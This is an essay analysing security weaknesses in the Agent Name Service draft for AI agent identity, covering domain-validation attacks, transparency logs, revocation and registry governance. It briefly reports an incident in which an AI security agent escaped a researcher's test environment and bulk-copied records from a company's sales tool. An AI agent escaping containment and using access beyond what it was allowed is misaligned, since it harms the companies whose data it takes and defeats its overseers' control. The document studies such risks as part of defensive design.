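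The second weakness was an expired domain. CAs used to be allowed to confirm a request by emailing the contact listed in WHOIS, the public record of who registered each domain. The registry for names ending in .mobi had moved its WHOIS server to a new domain and let the old one expire. In 2024 the security company watchTowr bought the old domain for $20 and put its own server there. Within days, more than 135,000 systems still using the old domain sent it queries. When the researchers asked GlobalSign for a certificate for `microsoft.mobi`, its system consulted their server and offered to send the confirmation to watchTowr's own email address, at which point the researchers stopped.

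The rules for public CAs have since caught up with both attacks:

- CAs must check a domain from several places on the internet at once. A false BGP announcement often spreads to only part of the internet, so a distant observer may still reach the real hospital. At least four remote locations now have to take part, rising to five on 15 December 2026, and only one of them may disagree.
- CAs may no longer use WHOIS contacts to confirm who controls a domain. The last deadline passed in July 2025.
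- Since March 2026, CAs have had to check DNSSEC signatures on a domain that has them, so forged DNS answers no longer fool them there.

The first measure can fail if the attacker announces a smaller block of addresses than the hospital does. Routers everywhere prefer the more specific route, so all the observers may reach the attacker instead of the hospital.

These rules come from the CA/Browser Forum and bind public CAs. They would protect the server certificate of an agent in ANS, but the registration authority runs its own domain check, and the April draft doesn't require it to check from more than one place. Courtney and colleagues require the registration authority to revoke an existing registration when a different operator passes the check for the same host name. This makes sense when a domain has been sold, but if a fraudster rerouted the check, the authority would revoke the real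 hospital agent's registration and leave the fraudster's in place.

The .mobi problem could also affect registries with richer entries. An operator that looks up company numbers, LEIs and medicines licences depends on web addresses that other bodies maintain, and some of these will eventually lapse.

### How Certificate Transparency works

Google's main concern about DigiNotar was that false certificates for Google's name could circulate for weeks without its knowledge. Google's engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, which puts certificates in logs that anyone can read. The IETF published it as an experimental specification in 2013.

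Before a CA issues a certificate, it sends a near-final version to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within a day, and the CA includes these promises in the finished certificate. Chrome and Safari began rejecting new certificates without them in 2018, and Firefox did the same on desktop computers in 2025. An intruder like the one at DigiNotar would now have to log the false certificate publicly, or most browsers would reject it.

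This would achieve little if the log's operator could quietly delete an entry later. A Merkle tree, a structure that Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s, makes such a change detectable. Take a log with eight entries:

```
                      root
                 /            \
            H1234              H5678
           /     \            /     \
        H12       H34      H56       H78
        / \       / \      / \       / \
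      H1   H2   H3   H4  H5   H6   H7   H8
```

At the bottom are the leaves. H3 is the SHA-256 hash of entry 3, H4 that of entry 4, and so on. Software then hashes the leaves in pairs, so H34 is the hash of H3 and H4 joined together. It hashes the results in pairs again until one value remains, the root. (The specification puts a 0 byte in front of an entry and a 1 byte in front of a pair before hashing. Otherwise somebody could present a pair of hashes as if it were an entry.)

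Changing one character of entry 3 changes H3, and therefore H34, H1234 and the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This commits the operator to every entry, in order, although the root and count take up only a few dozen bytes, plus the signature.

Suppose entry 3 is the registration of St Anne's purchasing agent. The wholesaler wants to confirm that it is in the log without downloading the other seven entries. The operator sends an inclusion proof, which consists of H4, H12 and H5678. The wholesaler's software does the rest:

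1. It hashes entry 3 to get H3.
2. It hashes H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. It hashes H12 with H34 to get H1234.
4. It hashes H1234 with H5678 to get the root, and compares this with the root that the operator signed.

If they match, entry 3 is in the tree, because a different entry would have a different hash.

A consistency proof lets the wholesaler check whether today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Suppose the wholesaler saved the signed root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of H1234 and H56. Now the log has eight entries, and the operator sends H1234, H56 and H78. The wholesaler hashes the first two together and checks that the result matches the saved root. Then it hashes H56 with H78 to get H5678, hashes H1234 with H5678, and checks the result against the new root. If the operator had altered entry 3 in the meantime, no value of H1234 would satisfy both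 checks.

These proofs stay short because each extra hash doubles the size of the log a proof can cover. The sample response in the draft by Courtney and colleagues comes from a log with 9,876,543 entries. Twenty-three levels of pairing cover only 8,388,608 entries, so the log needs 24, and an inclusion proof takes up to 24 hashes of 32 bytes, or 768 bytes. Sending the wholesaler all the leaf hashes would take about 316 megabytes. A proof for a log of a billion entries would need at most 30 hashes.

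### A log has to have readers

A false entry can have a valid inclusion proof, because the proof shows only that the operator recorded the entry and hasn't changed it since. A fraudster's registration that gets into the log therefore has the same protection as the hospital's.

In September 2025 it emerged that Fina, a Croatian CA, had issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said that they were internal tests and that somebody had entered the wrong address. Microsoft's software trusted Fina, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari didn't. The earliest certificate dated from February 2024, and all of them were in public logs. Cloudflare runs a service that alerts website owners to new certificates for their names, but it admitted that it had failed to watch properly for its own address.

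Cloudflare missed twelve certificates for its best-known address over a year and a half, so a hospital's IT department will probably miss one too. The hospital would need a monitor, a program or paid service that reads every new entry and alerts the hospital when its domain appears in one it didn't request. It would need the monitor even if it had never registered an agent, because a fraudster might register one in its name.

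#### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator can deceive even a careful monitor by showing it a different log from the one others see, which is called a split view. Suppose the operator of the eight-entry log builds two trees with the same first seven entries. In the tree it shows the wholesaler, entry 8 registers a thief's agent under the hospital's name, while in the tree it shows the hospital's monitor, entry 8 belongs to a florist. The two trees have different roots, and the operator signs both. The wholesaler's inclusion proof verifies, the monitor finds nothing unusual, and each party's consistency checks from one day to the next pass as long as the operator maintains both versions.

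The wholesaler and the hospital can expose an operator that shows them different logs by comparing the roots they received. Two different roots, both signed by the operator for a log of eight entries, prove misconduct. But a wholesaler meeting a new customer has no obvious way to make that comparison.

On the web, the main protection is to require several logs. Chrome requires promises from logs run by at least two different operators, so a split view takes two dishonest companies or two break-ins. The logs' readers are also strict. In 2021 a single flipped bit, possibly caused by a cosmic ray, made one of DigiCert's logs inconsistent with its own signed root. That log had to stop taking new entries, even though nobody suspected DigiCert of wrongdoing.

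### Who checks the ANS log?

ANS borrows much of this design. In the April draft, the log's software checks the registration authority's signature on each event in an agent's history (a registration, a renewal, a revocation) and adds the event to a Merkle tree. It publishes the event once the tree's new root is signed with a key kept on separate hardware or a separate service. Because the signing key isn't on the log's server, somebody who broke into that server couldn't hide the intrusion by editing files, as DigiNotar's intruder did.

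Courtney and colleagues argue that if one part of the system is compromised, the others can detect it. A hacked registration authority shows the limits of this claim. Suppose an intruder controls one for an afternoon, issues itself an identity certificate for `ans://v1.0.0.purchasing.st-annes.example` and logs a matching registration. The log accepts the event because the signature is genuine. A wholesaler that checks only whether the private CA issued the certificate will accept the intruder's order for morphine.

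A wholesaler that also looks up the agent's log entry through the hospital's DNS will probably detect the attack. The `_ans-badge` record there still points to the hospital's real entry, which contains the fingerprint of a different certificate. To avoid detection, the intruder would have to change the hospital's DNS as well.

That protection weakens if the same company runs the DNS. GoDaddy says it built its agent registry in a few months from its existing platform, using its DNS expertise and certificate systems that issue millions of certificates a year. Reusing the platform is sensible engineering, but it means a hospital could get its domain, DNS hosting, certificates, agent registration and log entry from one supplier, and a serious enough break-in there could reach them all. Courtney and colleagues bar the registration authority from writing certificate fingerprints in the DNS, but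 not from writing the record that points to the log.

#### Monitors that report to the registry

The draft's own monitors, which compare agents' live details with the log, should detect a changed DNS record within 24 hours. They must also distinguish a mismatch from an unreachable server. In the example above, a monitor could detect that the intruder's registration had no matching record in the hospital's DNS.

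A monitor can't remove anything, however. It publishes a signed finding with its evidence, and the registration authority decides what to do. The registration authority must not act on a report from a single monitor. Once enough of them agree, it repeats the check itself, then hides the agent from search services, which it can undo, before it considers revocation. (How quickly a revocation takes effect is a separate problem.)

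These rules protect the hospital from a malicious monitor that wants the hospital's agent taken down. They work badly when the registration authority itself made the false entry, because the reports go to that same authority. Since the reports are public, a wholesaler could read them directly and stop accepting the agent, but the draft doesn't include that in the wholesaler's checks.

The hospital could monitor the log itself, although the draft doesn't make this easy. The log's listed functions let a user look up an agent by the number the registration authority gave it, and the hospital wouldn't know the number of an agent it never registered. To find entries under its own domain, it would have to follow the stream of all events or pay a service to do so. Courtney and colleagues note that somebody who compromised the stream could suppress or delay events. A watcher could detect missing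 events by comparing the number it received with the log's size.

#### When one company runs both

Courtney and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their design. Their guarantee that each part can detect the compromise of another fails if the operators of the registration authority and the log work together. If one organization runs both, an intruder there could also forge events "with no independent check". This arrangement is the simplest to set up. The Agent Name Service project's reference software includes both a registration authority and a log so that developers can try the whole process on one computer.

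The main remedy they propose is to publish the log's root somewhere else. *HCS-27 Standard*, a draft by Snitker, another GoDaddy employee, describes how to do this. At regular intervals, such as every five minutes, the log's operator posts a checkpoint to Hedera, a public ledger run by a group of companies and other organizations. Each checkpoint contains the log's current number of entries and root, along with the same two values from the previous checkpoint. The entries stay in the log, and the ledger gives each checkpoint a place in the order and a time that the log's operator can't change afterward.

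Checkpoints give better protection against rewriting and backdating entries. In 2016, Mozilla found that the Chinese CA WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated hash function. With checkpoints, an ANS operator that inserted an entry today and dated it last March couldn't make it match the root it had posted in March.

Checkpoints can expose a split view too, if the wholesaler compares the root in its inclusion proof with the one on the ledger. If the thief's entry is only in the private version of the log, the roots won't match. But Snitker makes this comparison optional, and software that looks up agents under a related standard may not require it. Snitker also warns that a publisher could post two conflicting series of checkpoints, so the wholesaler has to know in advance which one is right. The standard recommends that registries publish a directory showing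 where each log's checkpoints appear, but it doesn't cover how publishers distribute their trust anchors, such as the log's public key. In the April draft, the log's own server supplies the key, which doesn't help anyone who suspects the server.

Above all, a checkpoint doesn't test whether an entry is true. If a company that runs both services openly registers a thief's agent under the hospital's name, the entry goes into the tree, the root goes onto the ledger, and every proof verifies. Courtney and colleagues present checkpoints as the primary defence against an operator that forges events, but checkpoints only prevent the operator from hiding or redating the forgery later, so somebody still has to notice it.

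The other proposed remedy, separate operators for registration and logging, has a similar limit. The second company would check that the registration authority had signed the event, but would not repeat the domain check. The separation does mean that a second organization would have to join in before anybody could show the hospital and the wholesaler different logs.

Copying the web more closely would limit the damage from a compromised log. A web certificate needs receipts from more than one log, so when an intruder reached the signing key of one of DigiCert's logs in 2020, the certificates in it still had receipts from other logs. In the April draft, each registration authority records its events in a single log. Courtney and colleagues warn that if somebody compromises that log's key, every record in it becomes untrustworthy. Requiring entries in two logs run by different companies would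 add a few hundred bytes to each check.

The wholesaler should also set its list of accepted logs, which is still optional in version 0.1.5 of the library that docs.rs' *ans-verify* documents.

### How browser makers remove a CA

Detecting a bad CA does little good if it can stay in business. On the web, browser and operating system makers can put a CA out of business by removing it from their lists of trusted CAs. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each publish conditions for staying on their lists, require regular audits, and expect CAs to explain their mistakes in public.

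The decision to stop trusting DigiNotar was easy because the company was small and its systems were badly compromised. The decision was much harder for Symantec, which by Google's count had issued more than 30 percent of the certificates valid on the web in early 2015. That September, Google searched the public logs and found a certificate for its own domain that it had never requested. Symantec had created it as a test. More cases followed, and in March 2017 Google's engineers accused Symantec of failing to supervise outside partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and said only 127 had been wrongly issued.

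Chrome couldn't stop trusting Symantec's certificates all at once without breaking a large part of the web, so Google set a timetable. Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, and website owners replaced their certificates in stages. Chrome stopped trusting the last of the old ones in October 2018, about nineteen months after the accusation.

Entrust lost browsers' trust in 2024 because of its conduct, not a break-in. Google cited six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. In one dispute that spring, Entrust was reluctant to meet the deadline for revoking about 26,000 certificates that lacked a required piece of information. Chrome kept accepting Entrust's existing certificates and refused only those whose earliest log timestamp fell after 11 November 2024. Apple and Mozilla set similar dates. Log timestamps are harder for a CA to falsify than the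 date it writes in a certificate, because other companies run the logs. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo within months. In 2025 Chrome applied the same method to two smaller CAs, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock.

Browser makers could do this because a handful of lists of trusted CAs covered nearly all users. When Chrome drops a CA, the CA's certificates become useless to most of its customers, who leave. Automatic updates deliver the change to billions of devices. The logs and public incident reports also gave browser makers evidence that outsiders could inspect, which made it harder for a CA to claim unfair treatment.

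### Who could remove an agent registry?

No single program has the influence over agent registries that Chrome has over certificate authorities. The decision to trust a registry is made separately in thousands of ordering systems, payment systems and software kits. If the wholesaler found that a registry was careless, it could delete that registry's root certificate, but it would lose every customer who had registered there, while the registry would lose only one of the companies that rely on it. The wholesaler might reasonably accept the risk.

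Courtney and colleagues hope that a standards body like the CA/Browser Forum will eventually govern competing registration authorities. That comparison leaves out the browser makers' power to remove CAs from their lists of trusted CAs, which is the part that worked. The Forum writes rules, and CAs are among its voting members. It has never removed a CA, because the browser makers control the lists.

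In the ANS design, the equivalent of a browser's root store is the bundle of registration authorities' root certificates that the ANS software would download. Whoever edits that bundle could remove a registration authority from every system that used the software, much as Google removed Entrust. The draft doesn't name an editor. Under the Linux Foundation, the project's technical steering committee governs the specification, which now covers log auditing and monitoring, and handles decisions escalated to it. GoDaddy employees hold three of the committee's five seats for now, so it would have a conflict of interest in judging a complaint about GoDaddy's registry. Browser makers have conflicts of interest too, and Google runs its own CA, but a CA that Google favoured would still have to satisfy Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla.

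A large platform such as Cloudflare or Visa could also make a careless registry nearly worthless by ignoring it, because Cloudflare checks signatures for many websites and Visa for many merchants. The same power would let these platforms shut out a competitor's registry or honest agents.

For controlled drugs, the medicines regulator looks like the best candidate to oversee registries. It licenses both wholesalers and hospitals, so it could tell every wholesaler in the country which registries to accept and withdraw approval from one that failed an inspection. It also has no stake in selling domain names. But it would need staff who can read a transparency log, and most regulators would have to hire them.

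Whoever takes on the job would also have to make sure customers have another registry to move to. Symantec's customers could choose among other certificate authorities and had more than a year to switch. A hospital that registered its agent with the only registry its wholesalers accept couldn't switch, so the regulator would need to approve at least two registries before it could credibly threaten to remove one.

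## How fast does a bad entry stop being trusted?

Removing a careless registry can take more than a year. Withdrawing a single entry has to be much faster. If a thief copies the key of a hospital's agent, the hospital can't stop the thief from placing orders with it. Only the wholesaler can refuse those orders, and it first has to learn that something is wrong. The web has had the same problem with certificates since the 1990s, and for most of that time its revocation systems worked poorly.

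### Revocation lists and status checks

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL). A CA signs and publishes a list of the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked, and a browser downloads the list and checks whether the certificate it has just received is on it. A stored list gradually goes out of date, and lists can suddenly grow very long. In April 2014, a bug called Heartbleed let attackers read private keys from the memory of many web servers. After Cloudflare had its managed certificates revoked, the list from its CA, GlobalSign, grew from 22 kilobytes to almost 5 megabytes.

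With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser queries the CA about one certificate and gets a signed answer. This slows the connection. Adam Langley, an engineer on Chrome, reported in 2012 that a successful check took a median of about 300 milliseconds and an average of nearly a second. When no answer came, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway, which is called failing open. Otherwise, a fault at one CA would have cut people off from every site that used that CA.

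But to use a stolen key against a website's visitors, a thief usually has to intercept their traffic, and can then block the status check too. Langley compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", and Chrome stopped making most of them that year.

Measurements found failures both in revoking certificates and in checking for revocations. Liang Zhang and colleagues found in 2014 that three weeks after Heartbleed became public, website owners had not replaced 73 percent of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 87 percent. Yabing Liu and colleagues reported in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015) that CAs had revoked more than 8 percent of unexpired certificates, but that mobile browsers never checked whether a certificate had been revoked. The list of important revocations that Google sent to Chrome covered 0.35 percent of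 all revocations.

### Who sees the lookups?

An OCSP request also reveals to the CA which site somebody is visiting. Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, gave privacy as its main reason for shutting down its OCSP service in August 2025. The service had been receiving about 340 billion requests a month. The CA/Browser Forum had already made OCSP optional for CAs in 2024. Firefox now downloads a compressed record of revocations, about 300 kilobytes a day, and checks certificates against it locally.

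Not everyone welcomes the move away from OCSP. *Why OCSP Now?*, a Verisign post on CircleID, argues that timely status information is still essential because a certificate's status can change after a CA issues it.

The wholesaler's lookups can expose private commercial information. If its software looks up St Anne's in the ANS log for every order, the log's operator learns that the two do business and roughly how often. After a year, the operator could reconstruct much of the wholesaler's customer list. Courtney and colleagues treat the privacy of queries as outside the registration authority's job. DNS lookups can reveal the same relationship to another company, because the code library *ans-verify 0.1.5* has ready-made settings that send them to Cloudflare, Google or Quad9.

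The agent can avoid both problems by sending the evidence itself. Websites do this through stapling, where a site fetches a recent OCSP response about its own certificate and includes it when setting up a connection. ANS's status tokens work similarly. The hospital's agent gets a signed, short-lived statement of its current status from the log and sends it with the order. The wholesaler checks the signature offline, and the log's operator never learns who received the token.

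### Shorter certificates

If revocation is unreliable, certificates can at least expire sooner. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum (2025) approved cutting the maximum lifetime of public certificates from 398 days to 47 and shortening the time for which a CA may rely on an old check of who controls a domain. The maximum lifetime falls in three steps (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*), and the 200-day limit is now in force (Hicks, *47-Day TLS Certificates*).

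| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of the domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

DigiCert explains that shorter lifetimes leave less time to misuse a compromised key. If the hospital replaces each certificate as it expires, and a thief steals the key on a random day, the certificate has half its lifetime left on average, which is 100 days under today's limit and about 24 from 2029. Let's Encrypt already offers six-day certificates, which would reduce the average to three days.

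These limits don't cover ANS identity certificates, and the sample registration in the April draft lasts seven months. Short lifetimes also don't stop a thief who controls the hospital's domain, because the thief can request a new certificate.

### A key stolen at 09:00

Suppose a thief copies the private key of the hospital's purchasing agent at 09:00. The hospital notices at 10:00, immediately asks the registration authority to revoke the agent's registration, and deletes the agent's DNS records. How long the thief can keep ordering depends on how the wholesaler verifies the agent.

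| How the wholesaler checks the caller | When it stops accepting the thief's orders |
|---|---|
| Looks up the log entry for every order | Seconds after 10:00 |
| Asks the private CA about the certificate for every order | By 10:05 |
| Looks up the log entry but reuses each result for five minutes | Shortly after 10:05 |
| Compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the DNS | By 11:00 |
| Accepts a status token that lasts an hour | By about 11:00 |
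| Waits for a monitor to notice that the DNS has changed | 10:00 the next day, or later |
| Checks only that the private CA signed the certificate | When the certificate expires, perhaps months later |

These times are targets, defaults, and sample values, not measurements. The April draft sets a target of 5 minutes for the private CA to show a revocation and 24 hours for monitors to detect DNS changes. The sample DNS records let a resolver keep an answer for an hour. The five-minute reuse is the default in the code of *ans-verify 0.1.2*, and the one-hour token comes from test data in *ans-types 0.1.4*, a companion library. There seem to be no published figures for how long a real ANS revocation takes to reach a receiving organization.

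The hour the hospital took to notice adds to all these delays, and no status check can shorten it. The monitors wouldn't help either, because copying a key doesn't change anything in the DNS.

The DNS row is also correct only if the hospital deletes the right record. In the draft, the registration authority's sample reply to a revocation request lists four records to delete but leaves out the one with the identity certificate's fingerprint, which the wholesaler would check. A hospital that followed the sample exactly would leave that record in place, and the wholesaler might accept the thief's orders until the certificate expired.

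Other mistakes could keep the stolen key working:

- The hospital might replace the key by registering a new version of the agent, as it would after a routine update. GoDaddy describes a grace period of 24 to 72 hours before its service revokes the old version, so the thief could go on ordering for up to three days.
- The hospital might mark the old version as deprecated, thinking that this disables it. The library documented by docs.rs still accepts deprecated agents and rejects only expired and revoked ones.
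- The wholesaler might check the certificate only when a connection opens. A thief who connected at 09:59 and kept the connection open could continue sending orders through it.

Long-lived access is also a problem outside agent registries. Wes (2026), in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, discusses September guidance from the US standards agency NIST on protecting login tokens. Even after defenders revoke a token or replace a signing key, an attacker may still have access to another system that accepted the token earlier.

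Unlike a company that sells data or sends payments, the wholesaler delivers morphine by van, so it has time to check the hospital's status when the order arrives and again just before dispatch. The second check can catch an order that the thief placed at 09:30, before anyone had revoked anything. With next-day delivery, even the one-hour delays in the table would then do little harm.

### Why a receipt isn't enough

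A log receipt proves only that the operator recorded a registration, so it stays valid after a revocation. The library documented on docs.rs keeps a verified receipt for 24 hours by default, and according to a code comment, the specification allows keeping it indefinitely. Keeping a receipt is safe as long as nobody treats it as evidence of the agent's current status.

The April draft makes this mistake easy. Gold requires a log proof, but an agent can supply it as a stored receipt, which the other side checks without contacting the log. A revoked agent could therefore pass at Gold. A separate, longer procedure for "high-assurance" checks compares the agent's current state with the latest log entry. The newer code handles this better because *ans-types* gives its highest level only to a caller with both a receipt and a valid status token.

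Developers at the wholesaler should also test how their software treats a revoked caller. The *ans-verify* documentation lists a status check in the steps for verifying a server but not in the steps for verifying a caller, though the code may well check status in both cases.

In *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts*, Schrock (2026) observes that developers are creating signed authorizations for agents faster than ways to withdraw them. Schrock proposes a signed statement that an authorization is no longer valid, which anyone can check offline. St Anne's could send one to every wholesaler it deals with. But a thief wouldn't pass the statement on, and a wholesaler that hadn't received one couldn't conclude that the authorization was still good.

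### When a stranger buys the domain

An entry can also go bad because the operator lets its domain expire. Suppose St Anne's merges with another hospital, moves to a new domain and stops paying for `st-annes.example`. After grace periods lasting a few weeks or months, a stranger can buy the name and will pass any check of who controls it.

The Belgian security researcher Inti De Ceukelaere bought more than a hundred lapsed domains that had belonged to public bodies, including police and social services. De Ceukelaere kept receiving email meant for the old owners and could have used password resets to get into some of their cloud accounts.

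Software registries have had the same trouble. Nusrat Zahan and colleagues reported in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2022) that 2,818 maintainers of packages in npm, the JavaScript collection, had email addresses at expired domains. Anyone who bought those domains could have taken over 8,494 packages. In May 2022, an attacker took over `ctx`, a package in PyPI, the main Python collection, in this way and published a version that stole passwords. PyPI now checks for expired domains and stops treating email addresses at those domains as verified.

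ANS offers some protection because, under the April draft, the registration authority revokes an agent's registration if checks of its domain keep failing. However, the next check could come months after the domain is sold. Many registrars also hide owners' names for privacy, so monitors that watch for a new owner can miss the change.

The stranger could then register an agent of their own. The registration authority would rightly revoke the hospital's old registration, but a scoring service that keeps an agent's history under its host name might credit the stranger with the hospital's years of prompt payment. With Web Bot Auth, the stranger could publish a new key at the old address, and the wholesaler's software would treat the stranger as an existing customer.

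The former owner may also keep a working certificate. In *Stale TLS Certificates* (2023), Zane Ma and colleagues studied this and other cases in which a third party holds a valid key for somebody else's domain. They found that such cases affected more than 15,000 new domains a day on average, and estimated that limiting certificate lifetimes to 90 days would reduce this exposure by 75 percent.

A wholesaler with the hospital's key in its address book would refuse the stranger's key. The wholesaler can also check the domain's creation date, which changes if the name was deleted and registered again, but not if someone bought it at auction before it was deleted. The simplest remedy is for the hospital to keep paying about ten dollars a year for the old name.

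### What if nobody answers?

Eventually the wholesaler will ask about an agent and get no reply. It can then accept the order (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). In the April draft, a caller that can't reach the log checks the other side's certificate and DNS fingerprint instead, and records that it did so. If the wholesaler copied this rule for incoming orders, a revoked agent with an unexpired certificate could have its orders accepted whenever the log was down.

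The project's software, *ans-verify 0.1.5*, is stricter. By default it rejects a caller after any error, though a developer can choose to accept a recent stored result instead. If a status token is missing or has expired, the library looks up the log entry instead, which is sensible because the entry is at least as current. *AIP* (2026), another agent identity proposal, makes revocation checks fail closed at two of its tiers.

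Failing open is somewhat less dangerous for the wholesaler than it was for browsers. A thief calling from another network isn't between the wholesaler and the log, so to block the check he would have to attack the log or the routes to it. But he can hire someone to do that, and one outage would expose every wholesaler that fails open.

The right choice depends on the value of the order. Suppose it costs the wholesaler $20 of staff time to hold an order and phone the hospital. If a fraudulent bandage order costs it $200, holding orders saves money when more than one in ten of the orders whose status check gets no answer are fraudulent. For morphine, where a fraudulent order costs $10,000, the threshold is one in 500. The usual fraud rate is a poor guide to the rate during an outage, because a thief who causes an outage will send orders during it.

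An outage can do harm under either rule. The draft sets an availability target of 99.9 percent for the registration authority, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year, but sets none for the log. If the log were down for nine hours, wholesalers that failed open could ship to revoked agents throughout that time. If they all failed closed, every hospital that relied on the log would have trouble ordering at once, including those that had run out of morphine.

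In November 2020, Apple's OCSP server became very slow, and Mac users found that their programs took minutes to open. Macs were supposed to open programs without the check if they couldn't reach the server, but they could still reach it, so they waited for a reply. On 18 November 2025, an oversized file in Cloudflare's bot-detection system disrupted much of the web for several hours. On an older version of Cloudflare's software, the fault gave every visitor the score of an obvious bot, so sites that blocked bots also blocked people.

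Status tokens can let the wholesaler keep checking the hospital's agent during a short log outage. If a token lasts an hour and the agent fetches a new one every 30 minutes, its current token always has at least half an hour left when the log goes down. A token that lasted a day and was replaced hourly would cover outages of up to 23 hours, but a thief could use a stolen one for up to a day after a revocation.

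The wholesaler can choose a different compromise for each product. Each token includes the time the log issued it, so the wholesaler could accept a token from that morning for bandages but require one less than ten minutes old for morphine. During an outage, bandage orders would continue, and a pharmacist would have to confirm each morphine order by phone.

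## Who decides which agents are admitted or removed?

A registry operator can also remove the wrong entry. If it refused to admit St Anne's, or removed it by mistake, the wholesaler's software would reject the hospital just as it would reject a thief. The amount of harm would depend on which of four powers the operator held.

| Power | What its holder decides | What a wrong decision costs St Anne's |
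|---|---|---|
| Assigning names | Who may use `st-annes.example` | Its name, and any history attached to it |
| Verifying operators | Whether the evidence shows that a hospital runs the agent | The means of convincing a wholesaler that has never dealt with it |
| Rating | How reliable the agent or hospital seems | Good credit terms, or a high place in search results |
| Blocking | Whether the agent's requests get through | The morphine |

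The April draft of ANS divides these powers. Domain registries and registrars assign the names, registration authorities verify who controls them, and separate companies rate agents and run search services. The wholesaler decides for itself which agents to block. Courtney and colleagues expect several companies to compete in each role, so that no single company controls how an agent is judged.

Some companies already combine these roles. Cloudflare sells domain names, verifies bots, scores how likely each request is to be automated, and blocks requests for the websites it protects. GoDaddy can sell a hospital its domain and certificates, and it also runs the registry and the log and displays "featured agents" on the registry's homepage. According to GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents*, the company can validate its own domain customers through their GoDaddy accounts, while everyone else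 has to pass the ACME check. This saves its customers some work but also gives a hospital a reason to buy its domain from the company that runs the registry.

### The case for a strong gatekeeper

CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes how an AI security agent escaped from a researcher's test environment and, on 30 October 2026, copied records in bulk from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, which sells login software. WorkOS did not work out whose agent it was, but the researcher read the company's notice and came forward.

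People who want strong gatekeepers have cases like this in mind. If every agent had to register before anyone would deal with it, the victim would know whom to call, and a single registry operator could cut the agent off everywhere at once. *Linux Foundation launches Agent Name Service for AI* (Sugue, 2026) quotes Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, who compares agent identity to a passport and wants companies to be able to revoke an agent's access "when trust changes". But nobody would have registered an escaped agent for a break-in, so a registry would have helped WorkOS only if its sales tool had refused unregistered callers.

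China tried strict admission for domain names. In December 2009, the registry for .cn began requiring business licences and other paperwork, and it barred individuals until 2012. By the registry's own count, the number of .cn names fell from 13.5 million to 4.4 million in a year. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu et al., 2011) found that spammers largely abandoned .cn, but many moved to .ru. The rule therefore protected .cn's reputation more than it protected people who read email. It also led GoDaddy to stop selling new .cn names, because of the documents it would have had to collect.

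A wholesaler that accepted only agents listed in one strict registry would benefit from that strictness even if fraudsters moved to other registries. But a village clinic that couldn't produce the paperwork to register its agent would be unable to order from that wholesaler through it.

### The case against

Cloudflare's signed agents program, which has since become part of Verified bots, drew an angry response in August 2025. In the post *The Web Does Not Need Gatekeepers*, a blogger writing as Positive Blue objected to developers having to register their agents with one company and called for open protocols for authentication and delegation instead.

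That month, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of hiding its crawler. Cloudflare had set up new websites that barred all bots, then asked Perplexity's service about them and got answers describing their contents. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking traffic it attributed to the hidden crawler. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for its own, and that an assistant fetching a page because a user asked for it isn't a crawler. It warned of a "two-tiered internet" in which access depends on whether infrastructure companies approve of a user's tools.

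Cloudflare gathered the evidence about the disputed traffic, judged it and penalized Perplexity, and no outside body heard Perplexity's side.

Cloudflare says that website owners make the final decision, that the signature protocol is open, and that anyone can publish a competing list. It also backs ANS. Sugue reports that Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, praised ANS for using existing infrastructure "rather than creating another proprietary system".

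St Anne's can publish its keys without asking anyone, which answers the claim that agents have to register with Cloudflare. But this argument is less convincing about who decides in practice, because Cloudflare's default settings can shut a bot out of many sites whose owners have never heard of the bot. Roughly a fifth of all websites use Cloudflare, and many owners never change the defaults. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new websites.

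GoDaddy also warns about other companies becoming gatekeepers. *ANS* (Bladel, 2026), a set of slides for a meeting of ICANN's contracted registries and registrars, describes a possible future of "closed gardens" run by two or three companies, with app-store fees, opaque governance and captive markets. Sine calls the result "private silos" and also expects large platforms to favour their partners. There is little evidence so far of such favouritism among agent registries, but a company that sells its own purchasing agent and also decides which agents are safe would have an obvious motive for it.

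### What a single root can and cannot do

The DNS has had a single root for four decades, which suggests that one root is tolerable if whoever controls it has little to decide. ICANN approves top-level domains such as .com, and the companies or countries that run those domains decide which names to allow under them. The root lists only top-level domains, so ICANN can't delete a name like `st-annes.example` from it.

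In late February 2022, days after Russia's invasion, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to revoke .ru and the other Russian top-level domains. ICANN refused, and its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that it was built to make the internet work, not to stop it from working. An organization that managed the root and also verified and rated Russian companies would have found it much harder to refuse.

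ICANN controls the layers below through contracts. Registrars, the companies that sell domain names under most endings, must sign ICANN's *2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, which sets rules for the accuracy of customers' details, how long registrars keep them, and customers' rights. They must also deposit copies of their records with a third party.

The deposit rule matters because registrars fail. In 2007, ICANN cancelled the accreditation of RegisterFly, a registrar whose customers were losing their domain names. ICANN had to go to court to get the customer records, and GoDaddy took over about 850,000 domains. After that, ICANN began enforcing the deposit requirement properly. An agent registry could copy this rule cheaply, so that St Anne's would keep its entry if the registry went bankrupt.

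Organizations at the top of a registry hierarchy keep power over its entries even when they delegate decisions to those below. Verisign, which runs .com, can disable any .com name, and American courts can order it to. In February 2012, US authorities seized bodog.com, a gambling site, through Verisign, although the domain's registrar was Canadian.

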